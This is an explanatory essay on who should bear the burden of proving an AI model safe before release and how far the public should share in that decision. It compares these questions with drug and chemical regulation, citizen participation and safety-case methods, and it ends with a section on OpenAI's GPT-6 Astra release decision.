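# Burden of proof and public participation in decisions to release advanced AI

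## What it means to shift the burden of proof and to involve the public

Two proposals recur in debates on how to govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI). One is that developers should have to show that a system is safe before they release it, and the other is that the public should have more say in what developers build and release. Both ideas have precedents outside AI. Regulators and campaigners have argued for decades about who must prove what when a new chemical or medicine comes to market, and in the 1960s residents of American cities fought officials over how much power they should have in planning their neighbourhoods.

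The AI systems in question are mostly general-purpose models, which people can use for many kinds of tasks, including many that the developer did not foresee. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Releasing a model means making it available to users outside the company that built it. Internal use is the developer's own use of a model, which may start well before release. The strictest version of the safety proposal is approval before release, under which nobody may release a model until an authority approves it.

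### The parts of a burden of proof

A burden of proof is a duty to produce evidence and to persuade whoever decides. The party that bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Producing evidence means running the tests, paying for them and handing over the results. A complete rule also needs a standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be, and a default, which is what happens if nobody meets that standard. For an AI model, the default is that the developer either may release it or must withhold it.

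In a lawsuit each party ordinarily has to prove the claims it makes, as *A comparative study on the governance approaches for biotechnological risks* illustrates with the practice of the International Court of Justice. When the claim is about pollution, whoever complains of harm has to prove it. Tickner, Raffensperger and Myers objected to this in a handbook that California's environmental protection agency reproduced (CalEPA, 2003). They objected that the public had to prove a substance was dangerous, while products counted as "innocent until proven guilty".

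Rules on mobile phones in aircraft show that one party can produce the evidence while another bears the burden of persuasion. Around 2000, cabin crew in the United States told passengers not to use a mobile phone at any time in flight. The evidence that phones disturb an aircraft's navigation was thin and anecdotal, and in 1999 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) commissioned a study to look for stronger evidence. The study found no interference. *The Precautionary Principle in Environmental Science* (Kriebel, Tickner and colleagues, 2001) reports that the FAA kept the ban anyway, because nobody had strong evidence that phones were safe. The agency produced the evidence, but those who wanted to change the rule bore the burden of persuasion. They had to meet a standard of strong evidence of safety, and because the evidence was inconclusive, the ban stayed in place as the default.

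Kriebel and colleagues then imagine the reverse case, in which nobody worried about phones at the start, passengers were already using them, and a few navigation systems failed while phones were switched on. A ban would take something away from people, and officials would probably want a cost–benefit analysis first, which would require estimating a risk that nobody can estimate with confidence. The physics is the same in both stories, but the status quo differs, and defaults tend to follow the status quo. In a ruling reprinted in *Agricultural biotechnology in the courts*, the Philippine Court of Appeals explicitly placed the burden on "those desiring to change the *status quo*". An AI model awaiting release is in the position of the phones in the true story, but once millions of people use it, it is in the position of the phones in the invented one.

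The standard of proof can matter as much as who bears the burden. By convention, scientists accept a finding as statistically significant only if chance alone would produce a result that strong less than 5% of the time, but they often accept a 20% risk of missing a real effect. Kriebel and colleagues point out that these conventions guard more against false alarms than against overlooking real harms. If regulators must prove harm to a scientist's standard, many harmful activities will continue. At the other extreme, a developer who had to prove absolute safety could release nothing, because, as Kriebel and colleagues concede, absolute safety can never be proven.

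AI developers can try to meet the burden of proof with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. An independent evaluator, a body outside the developer that tests its models or audits its safety practices, may produce some of the evidence or check it.

### From Rio to Wingspread

Arguments for shifting the burden of proof usually appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require action against serious threats before the science is settled. The English name translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, on which West Germany based its environmental policy in the mid-1970s. Kriebel and colleagues preferred "foresight principle" because "precaution" strikes many people as negative.

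Governments adopted a mild version of the precautionary principle in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The principle is limited to such threats and measures, requires states to act only within their capabilities, and does not assign the burden of proof to anyone. The declaration also does not connect it to Principle 10, which provides for public participation by giving citizens information about hazards, an opportunity to take part in decisions, and access to the courts.

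In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network, an American advocacy organisation, gathered 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators at Wingspread, a conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin. Their statement, published in the network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". It also requires the decision process to be "open, informed and democratic", to include the people the activity may affect, and to examine the alternatives, including doing nothing.

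Kriebel and colleagues condensed the Statement into four components: preventive action in the face of uncertainty, a burden of proof on the proponents of an activity, a search for alternatives, and more public participation. They describe the Statement as listing these components, though it covers all four in prose. Later writers often repeat the shorter version.

The Wingspread Statement has no legal force, and its list of participants includes no manufacturer. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the best-known legal critique of the idea, observes that reversing the burden of proof goes well beyond the Rio Declaration, and that everything then depends on what the party with the burden must show. The Statement does not define this. In the organisers' own account, proponents vouch for an activity's "harmlessness", which, read literally, means proving absolute safety,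 and nobody can do that. The participants also did not specify what power a "democratic" process gives the public.

What happens when a proponent fails to meet the burden of proof is a separate choice. Sunstein borrows a classification of approaches to regulating under uncertainty from the legal scholar Richard Stewart. In the mildest, uncertainty does not prevent regulation. A stricter one adds a margin of safety. Under still stricter approaches, the proponent of an uncertain but potentially serious hazard must show that it presents no appreciable risk. A proponent who cannot do so may have to use the best available technology or may be prohibited from proceeding. A failure of proof can therefore lead to either a conditional release or a ban.

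### A release decision in numbers

A small calculation shows when the default matters. Let *p* be the chance that a model is harmful. If it is harmful and the developer releases it, society suffers a net loss *L*. If it is safe and the developer withholds it, society misses out on a benefit *B*. Take withholding as the zero point. Release then brings *B* with probability 1 − *p* and costs *L* with probability *p*, so its expected value is

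(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* = *B* − *p*(*B* + *L*).

This is above zero when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*). With *L* = 99 and *B* = 1 the cut-off is 1/100, or 1%. It works as a risk threshold, the level of risk above which a developer may not release or use a system.

Now suppose that testing can narrow *p* only to between 0.5% and 5%. Release is worth +0.5 at the low end of that range and −4 at the high end. Suppose also that the standard of proof is strict, and a party succeeds only if the whole range lies on its side of the cut-off.

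| What the evidence shows about *p* | The developer must show that *p* is below 1% | The authority must show that *p* is above 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% to 0.8% | release | release |
| 0.5% to 5% | withhold | release |
| 2% to 5% | withhold | withhold |

The burden of proof determines the decision only when the evidence is unclear. The same test results then lead to opposite decisions depending on who bears the burden.

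Someone who commits to a single best estimate needs no default. For example, anyone who believed the midpoint of the disputed range, 2.75%, would withhold the model under either rule. Defaults are useful when the parties cannot agree on an estimate, or when whoever proposes one has an interest in the answer.

These numbers also give a reason to place the burden of proof on those who want to release. If the default is release and the truth is at the bad end of the range, the expected loss is 4. If the default is to withhold and the truth is at the good end, society forgoes 0.5. Withholding by default therefore risks the smaller loss. If *L* were only as large as *B*, the cut-off would be 50% and the case for caution would mostly disappear. This fits the view in *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* that a burden of proof is only a means to some further goal, such as giving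 more weight to avoiding certain harms.

There is also a practical argument for putting the burden of proof on firms. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs (2011) argues that a firm that must justify its product has a reason to research the risks before anyone is hurt. It has much less reason to do so if a lack of evidence counts in its favor.

### Sunstein's objection and the replies

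Sunstein accepts the Rio Declaration's version of precaution. He calls it a truism, but a useful one, because some people do demand certainty. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until it was sure of the problem. He objects to the strong version, which he defines as a requirement to regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

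He objects that nobody can obey such a rule. Regulating and not regulating both carry risks, so a regulator forbidden to take unproven risks could do neither. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Slow approval of medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also delays good ones. When the US government considered a tighter limit on arsenic in drinking water, estimates of the lives it would save each year ranged from about five to more than a hundred, at a cost of over $200 million a year. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would close some local water systems and send people to private wells with worse contamination.

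Sunstein uses psychology to explain why the principle would be popular if it gives no guidance. People feel losses more keenly than forgone gains. They trust nature more than technology, focus on dangers that come easily to mind, neglect how improbable a disaster is, and overlook the side effects of a remedy. On his account, a strong precautionary rule seems to give an answer because the person applying it considers one risk and overlooks the others.

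In the release example, if a developer must prove that *p* is zero, the model's benefit *B* has no effect on the decision, even if *B* includes lives that the model would have saved.

Sachs replies that few lawmakers would write the rule Sunstein attacks. He defines strong precaution as a presumption, which the proponent can overcome, in favour of regulating a product that poses serious threats. American law already contains many such presumptions, including the review of new drugs, and the regulators who apply them evidently reach decisions. The proponent's task can even be a cost–benefit test, which requires proof that the product's benefits outweigh its costs. The left-hand rule in the table has this form, because the developer must show that *p* is below a cut-off that already includes *B*. Sachs also concedes that strong precaution should not govern every risk.

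The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to repair the precautionary principle by putting two constraints on any version of it, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, a review of his book. It must be consistent, meaning that a version that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. It must also be efficient, preferring the cheaper of two precautions. A ban on nuclear power would fail the consistency test if the extra coal smoke posed the kind of threat that prompted the ban. Ahteensuu (2007) also defends the principle, arguing that the charges of vagueness, incoherence and harmful side effects defeat only implausible readings of it. He concludes that the burden of proof remains on those who reject the principle.

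These replies seem enough to defend shifting the burden of proof. Sunstein's argument defeats a rule with an impossible standard, but lawmakers can set a standard that is possible to meet. His argument is still useful as a warning about which costs and benefits get counted. A regulator who blocks a model will hear about the dangers in great detail, but the people whom the model would have helped may never know that they lost anything. The cut-off also works only if someone can put figures on *L* and *B*. If those are as uncertain as *p*, requiring the developer to prove that benefits outweigh costs may come close to requiring the impossible again.

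### How much risk to accept, and who decides

Evidence helps to estimate *p*, the probability of harm, but it helps much less in judging how bad a given harm would be compared with the benefits people would forgo. Suppose two people agree that *p* lies between 0.5% and 5%. One gives the harm nine times the weight of the benefit, so her cut-off is 10% and she would release the model. The other gives it 499 times the weight, so his cut-off is 0.2% and he would withhold it. Further testing that only narrows *p* within that range will not settle their disagreement. Kriebel and colleagues describe this more generally as a grey area in which science alone cannot and should not decide policy, because the value judgements call for a political decision.

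Attitudes to risk vary as well. Sunstein offers a choice between losing $20 for certain and a 1% chance of losing $1,980. The gamble is slightly better, with an average loss of $19.80, but he reports that most people would gladly give up the $20. The larger loss is 99 times the smaller, the same ratio as *L* to *B* in the example, so a public with these preferences would set the cut-off somewhat below 1%. Sunstein accepts that a democratic government might follow its citizens in this, but he denies that it justifies strong precaution.

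The public may also have views on which question should be asked. Kriebel and colleagues describe neighbours of a power plant who ask a scientist whether it is harming their health. The scientist instead works out whether the plant's emissions exceed the legal limit, a question that the available tools can answer, and is puzzled when the neighbours leave dissatisfied.

This is why the Wingspread participants wanted both a shifted burden of proof and public participation. The two don't have to go together, since an authority can demand strict proof of safety without consulting anyone, and a town can vote on a project whose builder doesn't have to prove anything. They can also conflict, because a well-informed public might want to accept a risk that the burden of proof would rule out.

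"Involving the public" covers arrangements that give the public very different amounts of power. In a consultation, the decision-maker asks for views and is free to ignore them. In a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to mirror the population hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. Members of the public may also hold seats on a board that decides, or the public may decide by a binding vote.

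*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) gives the classic ranking of forms of participation by how far citizens can determine the outcome. Arnstein based it on what she had seen as chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US federal programme for run-down urban areas. On the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win people over or to "cure" them. She classes the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism, because people may speak but officials still decide. Citizens have real power only on the top three rungs, which are, in ascending order, partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

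Her cases from New Haven, Connecticut, show how far apart the rungs are. Officials called residents of the Hill neighbourhood to a large meeting about a proposed Model Cities grant. They ran the meeting themselves and asked for a show of hands on items such as a health clinic, which an observer compared to "asking who favors motherhood". The residents, who had not helped to draft the proposal, then demanded control. They got a neighbourhood corporation that prepared the whole plan, received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant, and held 11 of the 21 seats on the board that reviewed the result.

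The number of seats the public holds is a poor guide to how much power it has. In Arnstein's scheme, appointing a few hand-picked members whom the majority can outvote is placation. Residents in Philadelphia had only 5 of 11 seats, but she counts the arrangement as a partnership because no plan could go to the city council until the residents' organisation had reviewed it and settled any differences. Arnstein did not discuss citizens' assemblies. By her definitions, an assembly whose advice officials may discard ranks no higher than placation, however well it deliberates, and it ranks higher only if a rule obliges officials to act on its advice. A binding vote gives the public the final decision, but only on one question, and whoever words that question keeps considerable influence.

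The ladder measures only how much power the public has. Participation on a low rung can still improve a decision. In Denver, planners had assumed that poor residents needed lessons in how to shop. The residents explained that the overpriced local stores also gave credit and cashed their cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Giving the public more power doesn't guarantee wise decisions, and Arnstein took seriously the complaints that community control was costly, inefficient and open to opportunists. She also recorded Daniel Moynihan's more basic objection that elected city councils already represent the community. Adam Walinsky replied that Bedford-Stuyvesant, a district of New York with 450,000 people, got its first member of Congress only in 1968, and only after a lawsuit.

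Residents could also make only limited use of their power if they could not judge what officials showed them. Philadelphia's residents had a contract worth more than $20,000 a month, part of which paid for their own planners and technicians. Members of the public with a say over a frontier model would need similar funding for their own experts, since the developer will usually have run most of the tests.

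## Medicines and chemicals: what happened when makers had to show safety

Since 1938, American drug makers have had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new medicine, and since 1962 they have also needed a regulator's approval. Makers of industrial chemicals faced much lighter duties in the United States and, from 2007, much heavier ones in the European Union (EU). Both industries have a long record of the benefits and drawbacks of shifting the burden of proof.

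### Two steps in American drug law

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold an antibacterial drug, sulfanilamide, dissolved in the poison diethylene glycol. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No federal law required the company to test the mixture. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize it only because the label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol.

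Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. Manufacturers now had to file an application with reports of safety tests before selling a new drug across state lines, but the default still favoured release. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened, according to the agency's *1962 Drug Amendments*. Manufacturers had filed 13,000 applications by 1962, or more than 500 a year, according to the FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments*.

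Officials could stop the review deadline from running by declaring an application incomplete. In April 1954 Marko Durovic submitted an application for Krebiozen, a supposed cancer remedy, and 40 days later the government replied that the application lacked two items and could not be filed. Durovic's side later argued in court that the drug had become legal simply because the deadline had passed, according to a ruling published by Justia, a legal database.

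Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, used the same tactic against thalidomide, a sedative that European doctors were giving to pregnant women for morning sickness. The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in 1960. Kelsey thought the safety data poor and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. *Safe before sale* (2023), a study by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, puts the worldwide toll at 20,000 children with deformities and 80,000 miscarriages and infant deaths, though other estimates are lower. Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the American market under the 1938 Act, but Merrell had already given samples to more than 1,000 doctors in the name of research, and about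 20,000 Americans took them.

The *Drug Amendments of 1962* barred the sale of a new drug until the government approved it. Officials had 180 days to approve an application or offer the applicant a hearing, but if they missed the deadline, the drug no longer went on sale automatically. They had to refuse an application if the tests did not show that the drug was safe for the uses on its proposed label, or if they had "insufficient information" to tell whether it was.

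Manufacturers also had to show that a drug worked. The law required "substantial evidence", which it defined as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug had the effect its label claimed. Congress also allowed the government to demand animal tests before any trial on people, and required investigators to obtain patients' consent, with some exceptions.

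Approval did not end the manufacturer's burden of proof. The government had to withdraw a drug if new evidence showed it to be unsafe, or if new evidence, weighed with the old, meant the drug was "not shown to be safe". Officials with new grounds for doubt therefore did not have to prove harm.

The duty to show effectiveness also applied to older products. The Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part II* (2024) recounts that government contractors tested drugs that had come to market between 1938 and 1962. One company, which sold citrus extracts for complaints ranging from bleeding to ulcerative colitis, fought the review up to the US Supreme Court and lost there in 1973. By 1984 the FDA had reviewed 3,443 products and found 1,051 ineffective.

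### From the laboratory to the decision

A company today starts with laboratory and animal studies, then must file an investigational new drug application before it can test the drug on people. The FDA has 30 days to object. *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, from the Congressional Research Service, describes three phases of trials, run in sequence. Phase I usually looks for toxic effects in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase II moves to patients, often a few hundred, and Phase III may enrol several thousand. The company submits the results in a new drug application, and the FDA reviews the drug's safety and effectiveness, its label and its manufacture.

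Before the main trials, FDA staff and the company agree on endpoints, the measurements that will determine whether the drug has worked. A surrogate endpoint stands in for the outcome that patients care about. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, gives the example of a shrinking tumour, which doctors can observe sooner than remission.

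The FDA has traditionally wanted two successful trials, although since 1997 it has been able to accept one with supporting evidence. Under the usual 5% significance threshold, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing beneficial in a single trial and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in two independent trials. The same threshold that protects products when regulators must prove harm keeps drugs with only weak evidence of benefit off the market when makers must provide the proof.

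Trials reveal much less about rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular injury, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. An injury that strikes 1 patient in 10,000 would probably not appear in the trial, yet it would harm about 100 people once a million had taken the drug. The FDA therefore often asks for further studies after approval, when it has less leverage. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a count of the 85 follow-up studies promised for drugs approved in 2008. Companies had completed 26 of them five years later.

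### Lives saved and drugs delayed

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known attack on the 1962 amendments. He used pre-1962 data to relate the number of new drugs each year to the size of the market, then used that relationship to estimate how many drugs would have appeared without the amendments. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the amendments and about 16 a year afterwards, far fewer than he projected. He found little sign that doctors had been wasting much money on useless new drugs before 1962, so he saw little benefit to offset the loss of new drugs. He estimated that the net cost to consumers was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on prescription drugs.

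Peltzman's critics replied that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962 and had fallen in other countries too. A simple count also gives a minor variation on an existing medicine the same weight as a cure. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had tightened its rules later and less. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the British decline would have happened in the United States anyway, regulation roughly doubled the research cost of each new drug. That is a large effect, but much smaller than the sixfold increase a simple before-and-after comparison suggests. The 1,051 ineffective products are also hard to reconcile with Peltzman's view that the market had been removing bad drugs on its own.

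Kelsey stopped thalidomide under the older law, so the case doesn't settle the argument. Her success is evidence for requiring makers to prove safety, while Peltzman was mainly estimating the cost of also requiring them to prove effectiveness.

In the same year as Peltzman's paper, the physician William Wardell provided evidence for the "drug lag" debate. He compared new medicines in Britain and the United States over the previous decade and found that nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Some of the drugs missing from the United States were valuable, but one was practolol, a heart drug whose manufacturer withdrew it from general use in 1975 after it damaged patients' eyes and abdominal linings. Delay can deprive patients of a valuable drug or protect them from a harmful one, and nobody knows in advance which it will do.

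Much of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for staff, in return for meeting review deadlines. The FDA kept the same burden and standard of proof. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 report by the General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress. Safety withdrawals rose slightly, from 3.1% of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees to 3.5% in the following eight. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life and led to the loss of at most 56,000.

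Deadlines and fees also caused problems. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who later wrote on AI with Ezell, reported with colleagues that drugs approved just before a deadline had more serious safety problems later, though the FDA disputed the data. The AI Now Institute objects that the agency must regularly account for its budget to the companies that pay the fees, and that this gives them leverage over their regulator.

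### Patients and the public in drug approval

The 1962 amendments gave the general public no part in the decision. They let an applicant appeal to the courts if the government refused or withdrew approval of its drug, but gave no appeal to a patient who thought an approval reckless. The main public forum today is the advisory committee, a panel of outside experts that often includes a patient or consumer representative. The FDA consults these committees on difficult applications and must set aside time at their meetings for anyone to speak.

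The FDA is free to ignore its advisory committees' votes. In November 2020 a committee considered aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, and no member voted that the main trial showed it to be effective. The FDA approved the drug the following June based on a surrogate endpoint, and three committee members resigned. Committee members may also have ties to the industry. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that about a quarter of members had conflicts of interest over a five-year period, and that the FDA regularly waived the rule barring them from taking part because it needed their expertise.

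People with AIDS had far more influence, and they gained it mainly outside this system. In the late 1980s most patients had no effective treatment and could expect to die before a drug in early trials reached the market. On 11 October 1988 more than 1,000 members and supporters of the activist group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. They wanted earlier access to experimental drugs and an end to trials that gave dying patients a placebo. Later that month the FDA issued rules it had already been preparing, which allowed it to approve drugs for life-threatening diseases after Phase II trials. In 1989 a "parallel track" began to supply the antiviral drug ddI to patients who could not join a trial. Accelerated approval, introduced in 1992, lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a real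 benefit. The company must then complete a confirmatory trial.

Manufacturers kept the burden of proof throughout, but the public had pushed for a lower standard of proof. Wingspread's participants expected a democratic process to support precaution, but here public pressure weakened it. In the terms of the previous section's release example, a patient with no other treatment faced an enormous loss from waiting (*B*), and the extra harm from a bad drug (*L*) seemed small, so the patient would accept a high probability of harm.

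The activists' power came from their knowledge and from researchers' need for their cooperation, rather than from a vote. They learned the science well enough to argue about trial design, and researchers needed them since patients who distrusted a trial could share pills or drop out. By 1990 activists had won seats on the committees of the government's AIDS trials network. The activists in those seats could affect whether a trial worked, although Arnstein would have counted a few seats as placation.

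Some AIDS activists later reconsidered their push for faster drug approval. The European Concorde trial reported in 1993 that early treatment with the drug AZT raised patients' immune cell counts, a common surrogate endpoint, without prolonging their lives. The following year the Treatment Action Group, an offshoot of ACT UP, asked the FDA not to rush the approval of a new drug, saquinavir, and to demand a larger trial. Other activists were furious. Marks, in *Automating FDA Regulation*, reports the more general criticism that accelerated pathways accept weaker evidence in exchange for a promise of closer scrutiny later. In 2022 government inspectors found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had unfinished confirmatory trials, about a third of them overdue.

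### Chemicals under opposite burdens

When Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976, it let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without review. A company with a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making it, but did not have to test it, and could start production if the agency did not act in time. The 1938 drug law also let makers proceed if the regulator did not act, but it required them to produce safety data. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office reported that only about 15% of TSCA notices for new chemicals contained any health or safety test data.

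Before ordering a test, the EPA had to show that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that exposure to it was substantial, which was hard to do without data. By 2005 it had required testing of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 older chemicals. Banning a chemical was even harder. The EPA spent ten years building its case against asbestos and banned most uses in 1989. Although everyone involved knew that asbestos caused cancer, a federal court struck down most of the ban two years later, partly because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome remedy.

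A 2016 reform put new chemicals under something like the 1962 rule for drugs. The EPA must now reach a decision before production begins, and if it has too little information, it must restrict the chemical until it has more. For chemicals already on the market, the agency still has to establish the risk, but it can order tests more easily and no longer has to choose the least burdensome remedy. In 2024 it banned the one type of asbestos that American companies still imported. The reform also caused delays, as the 1962 rule had for drugs. The auditors found in 2023 that the EPA had typically finished fewer than 10% of its reviews of new chemicals within the 90 days.

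The EU's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, applies to old and new chemicals alike. Under its principle of "no data, no market", any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with a dossier of safety information, and larger tonnages require more tests. By the last main deadline in 2018, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances. In Europe, a solvent needed a dossier even if American producers could sell it without any toxicity tests.

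However, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) registers a substance without approving it. The agency checks that the dossier is complete, and the company may start production unless the agency objects within three weeks. Officials examine the quality of the data later, and at first the law required them to do this for only 5% of dossiers. In 2018 ECHA carried out 286 such checks and found important safety information missing in 211, or 74%. It picks dossiers that look suspicious, so the figure overstates how common the problem is. German federal authorities examined high-volume substances more systematically and still found about a third of dossiers clearly deficient. Companies had filled gaps with arguments for skipping a test or with data on similar substances. They went on selling in the meantime, because an unexamined dossier gave the same market access as a good one. The EU has since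 raised the minimum share of dossiers that ECHA must check to 20%.

Only the most hazardous substances, such as some that cause cancer, need authorisation under REACH. The applicant must show either that it controls the risk adequately or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. This process comes close to what the Wingspread participants wanted, including the search for alternatives. The public can submit comments and information on alternatives but cannot vote on the decision.

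American law gives the public a different kind of power. Anyone may petition the EPA to regulate a chemical. If the agency refuses, the petitioner can go to court, but bears the burden of proving that the chemical poses an unreasonable risk. Opponents of fluoride in drinking water filed such a petition in 2016. A federal judge ruled in their favour after two trials, but not until 2024, and few members of the public could pursue a case for eight years. The government appealed.

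### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

In *An FDA for Algorithms*, the lawyer Andrew Tutt (2017) proposed a federal agency that would have to approve complex and dangerous algorithms before they could be sold. Approval would require showing that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use and that safeguards would prevent harmful misuse. For a self-driving car, he suggested a standard of fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, with 95% confidence, which was roughly the rate for human drivers in 2012.

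Meeting that standard by road testing alone would take about 265 million miles without a fatal accident. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12 years to cover that distance. The test would be expensive, but the criterion for passing would be clear to everyone.

The 1962 amendments require makers to show that a drug is safe and effective for the uses on its label, but a general-purpose model that drafts letters, writes software and answers medical questions has no such label. If the developer named only a few uses, most of what people do with the model would fall outside the approval, and trials for every use would be impossible to run. Doctors also prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, but they are trained and licensed, and insurers may refuse to pay. Tutt would make unapproved uses punishable, which is workable for a cruise control approved only for motorways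 but much less so for a chatbot.

The AI Now Institute concludes that FDA-style review suits finished applications much better than the models they are built on. A hospital's diagnostic tool has a stated purpose, and a regulator can check whether it works. The institute would require at least documentation of the underlying model, including its training data, and suggests looking to financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system. It takes no position on whether to create a new agency.

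The Ada Lovelace Institute wants to require approval, with outside audits, before developers release the most capable models, and a second approval for high-risk applications. It argues that one flawed model can spread the same fault to thousands of products. It also admits that nobody yet understands or agrees on how a general-purpose model leads to harm. By contrast, toxicologists testing a drug know to look at the liver, and Carpenter and Ezell note that they have well-established ways to measure damage to it. Developers can hire testers to attack a model and look for dangerous behaviour, but the testers mostly try attacks that someone has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that banks passed before 2008, none of which included a severe enough fall in house prices.

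Showing safety would remain difficult even with a numerical threshold. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers show regulators that the probability of each kind of catastrophe is below a set level, with 1 in 100,000 as an illustrative figure for biological weapons. A drug company can count injuries among patients, but a developer has no comparable series of releases in which to count attacks. It would have to argue from indirect evidence, such as the model's behaviour in tests, the model's internal workings and the company's security. Regulators could still judge such a case, but the standard of proof would depend much more on expert judgement than it does in a drug trial.

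Chemicals may be the closer comparison in this respect, since a solvent can also end up in thousands of products. REACH deals with this partly by testing for hazards, such as whether a substance causes cancer, and by requiring more evidence as the volume rises. A regulator could similarly test a model for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, and require more evidence from developers with more users. But AI testing has no equivalent of the standard laboratory methods that chemists spent decades agreeing on. Developers and customers also keep modifying models after testing, whereas a molecule stays the same, so a regulator would have to decide when an updated version counts as a new product.

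Drug regulation also assumes that the danger begins with sale. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug on a laboratory shelf threatens hardly anyone, but someone can steal or misuse a model before release. Approval before release might come too late, so they raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs. They think regulators could detect these runs by the computing power they use, particularly if only a few companies can afford that much.

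The incentive to produce evidence carries over best to AI. The AI Now Institute, drawing on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, argues that drug companies learned how their products worked because they could not sell them otherwise. Companies that expect to bring more products to the same regulator also have a reason to stay on good terms with it. The record on chemicals shows how much the incentive depends on someone reading the evidence before the product goes on sale. A law that only required AI developers to file a safety document would probably produce many documents of the kind ECHA found. Reading them properly takes money, as the FDA's backlog before 1992 showed.

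Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson oppose AI licensing altogether, warning in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* that it would lead to technological stagnation. Peltzman's work makes this worry reasonable, though his figures don't show how large the loss would be for AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that high testing costs could also protect the biggest companies from competition. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* also argues that requiring approval for a tool that generates speech resembles prior restraint, a form of censorship that American courts rarely allow. A court could therefore strike down an AI approval law as unconstitutional, however well Congress designed it. No comparable argument stood in the way of the 1962 amendments.

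The proposals are less definite on public participation. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests options ranging from consultations to citizens' juries and shared decision-making, but doesn't choose among them. The AI Now Institute points out a difference from medicine. The AIDS activists were asking for drugs they would take themselves, so they stood to gain from early access and to suffer if the drug was bad. When an employer buys software to screen job applicants, the employer benefits but the applicants suffer from its errors. A regulator that consulted only "users" would therefore hear from the employer and not the applicants.

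## GPT-6 Astra: a developer sets and judges its own burden of proof

In August and September 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, held back work on its model GPT-6 Astra until it had convinced itself that the model was safe enough to release. A drug company has to convince a regulator that can refuse its product, but OpenAI had written the standard itself, ran its own tests, and made the decision. Researchers had already worked out in some detail how a developer could meet such a burden of proof, which helps in judging what OpenAI did.

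### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives state what "safe enough" means, for example that the risk of a certain disaster stays below a threshold. The arguments explain why the system meets those objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. The scope gives the conditions under which the conclusion holds, such as who can use the model and which safeguards are running. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe unless the developer convinces them otherwise, so the default is to withhold the model.

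Safety cases emerged in industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Before then, companies followed fixed design rules, which critics thought gave them little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. A developer's safety case therefore has to explain why passing a set of tests makes serious harm unlikely, not just list the tests that the model has passed. If the case relies on a company policy that requires extra safeguards above a certain level of capability, it also has to justify that level.

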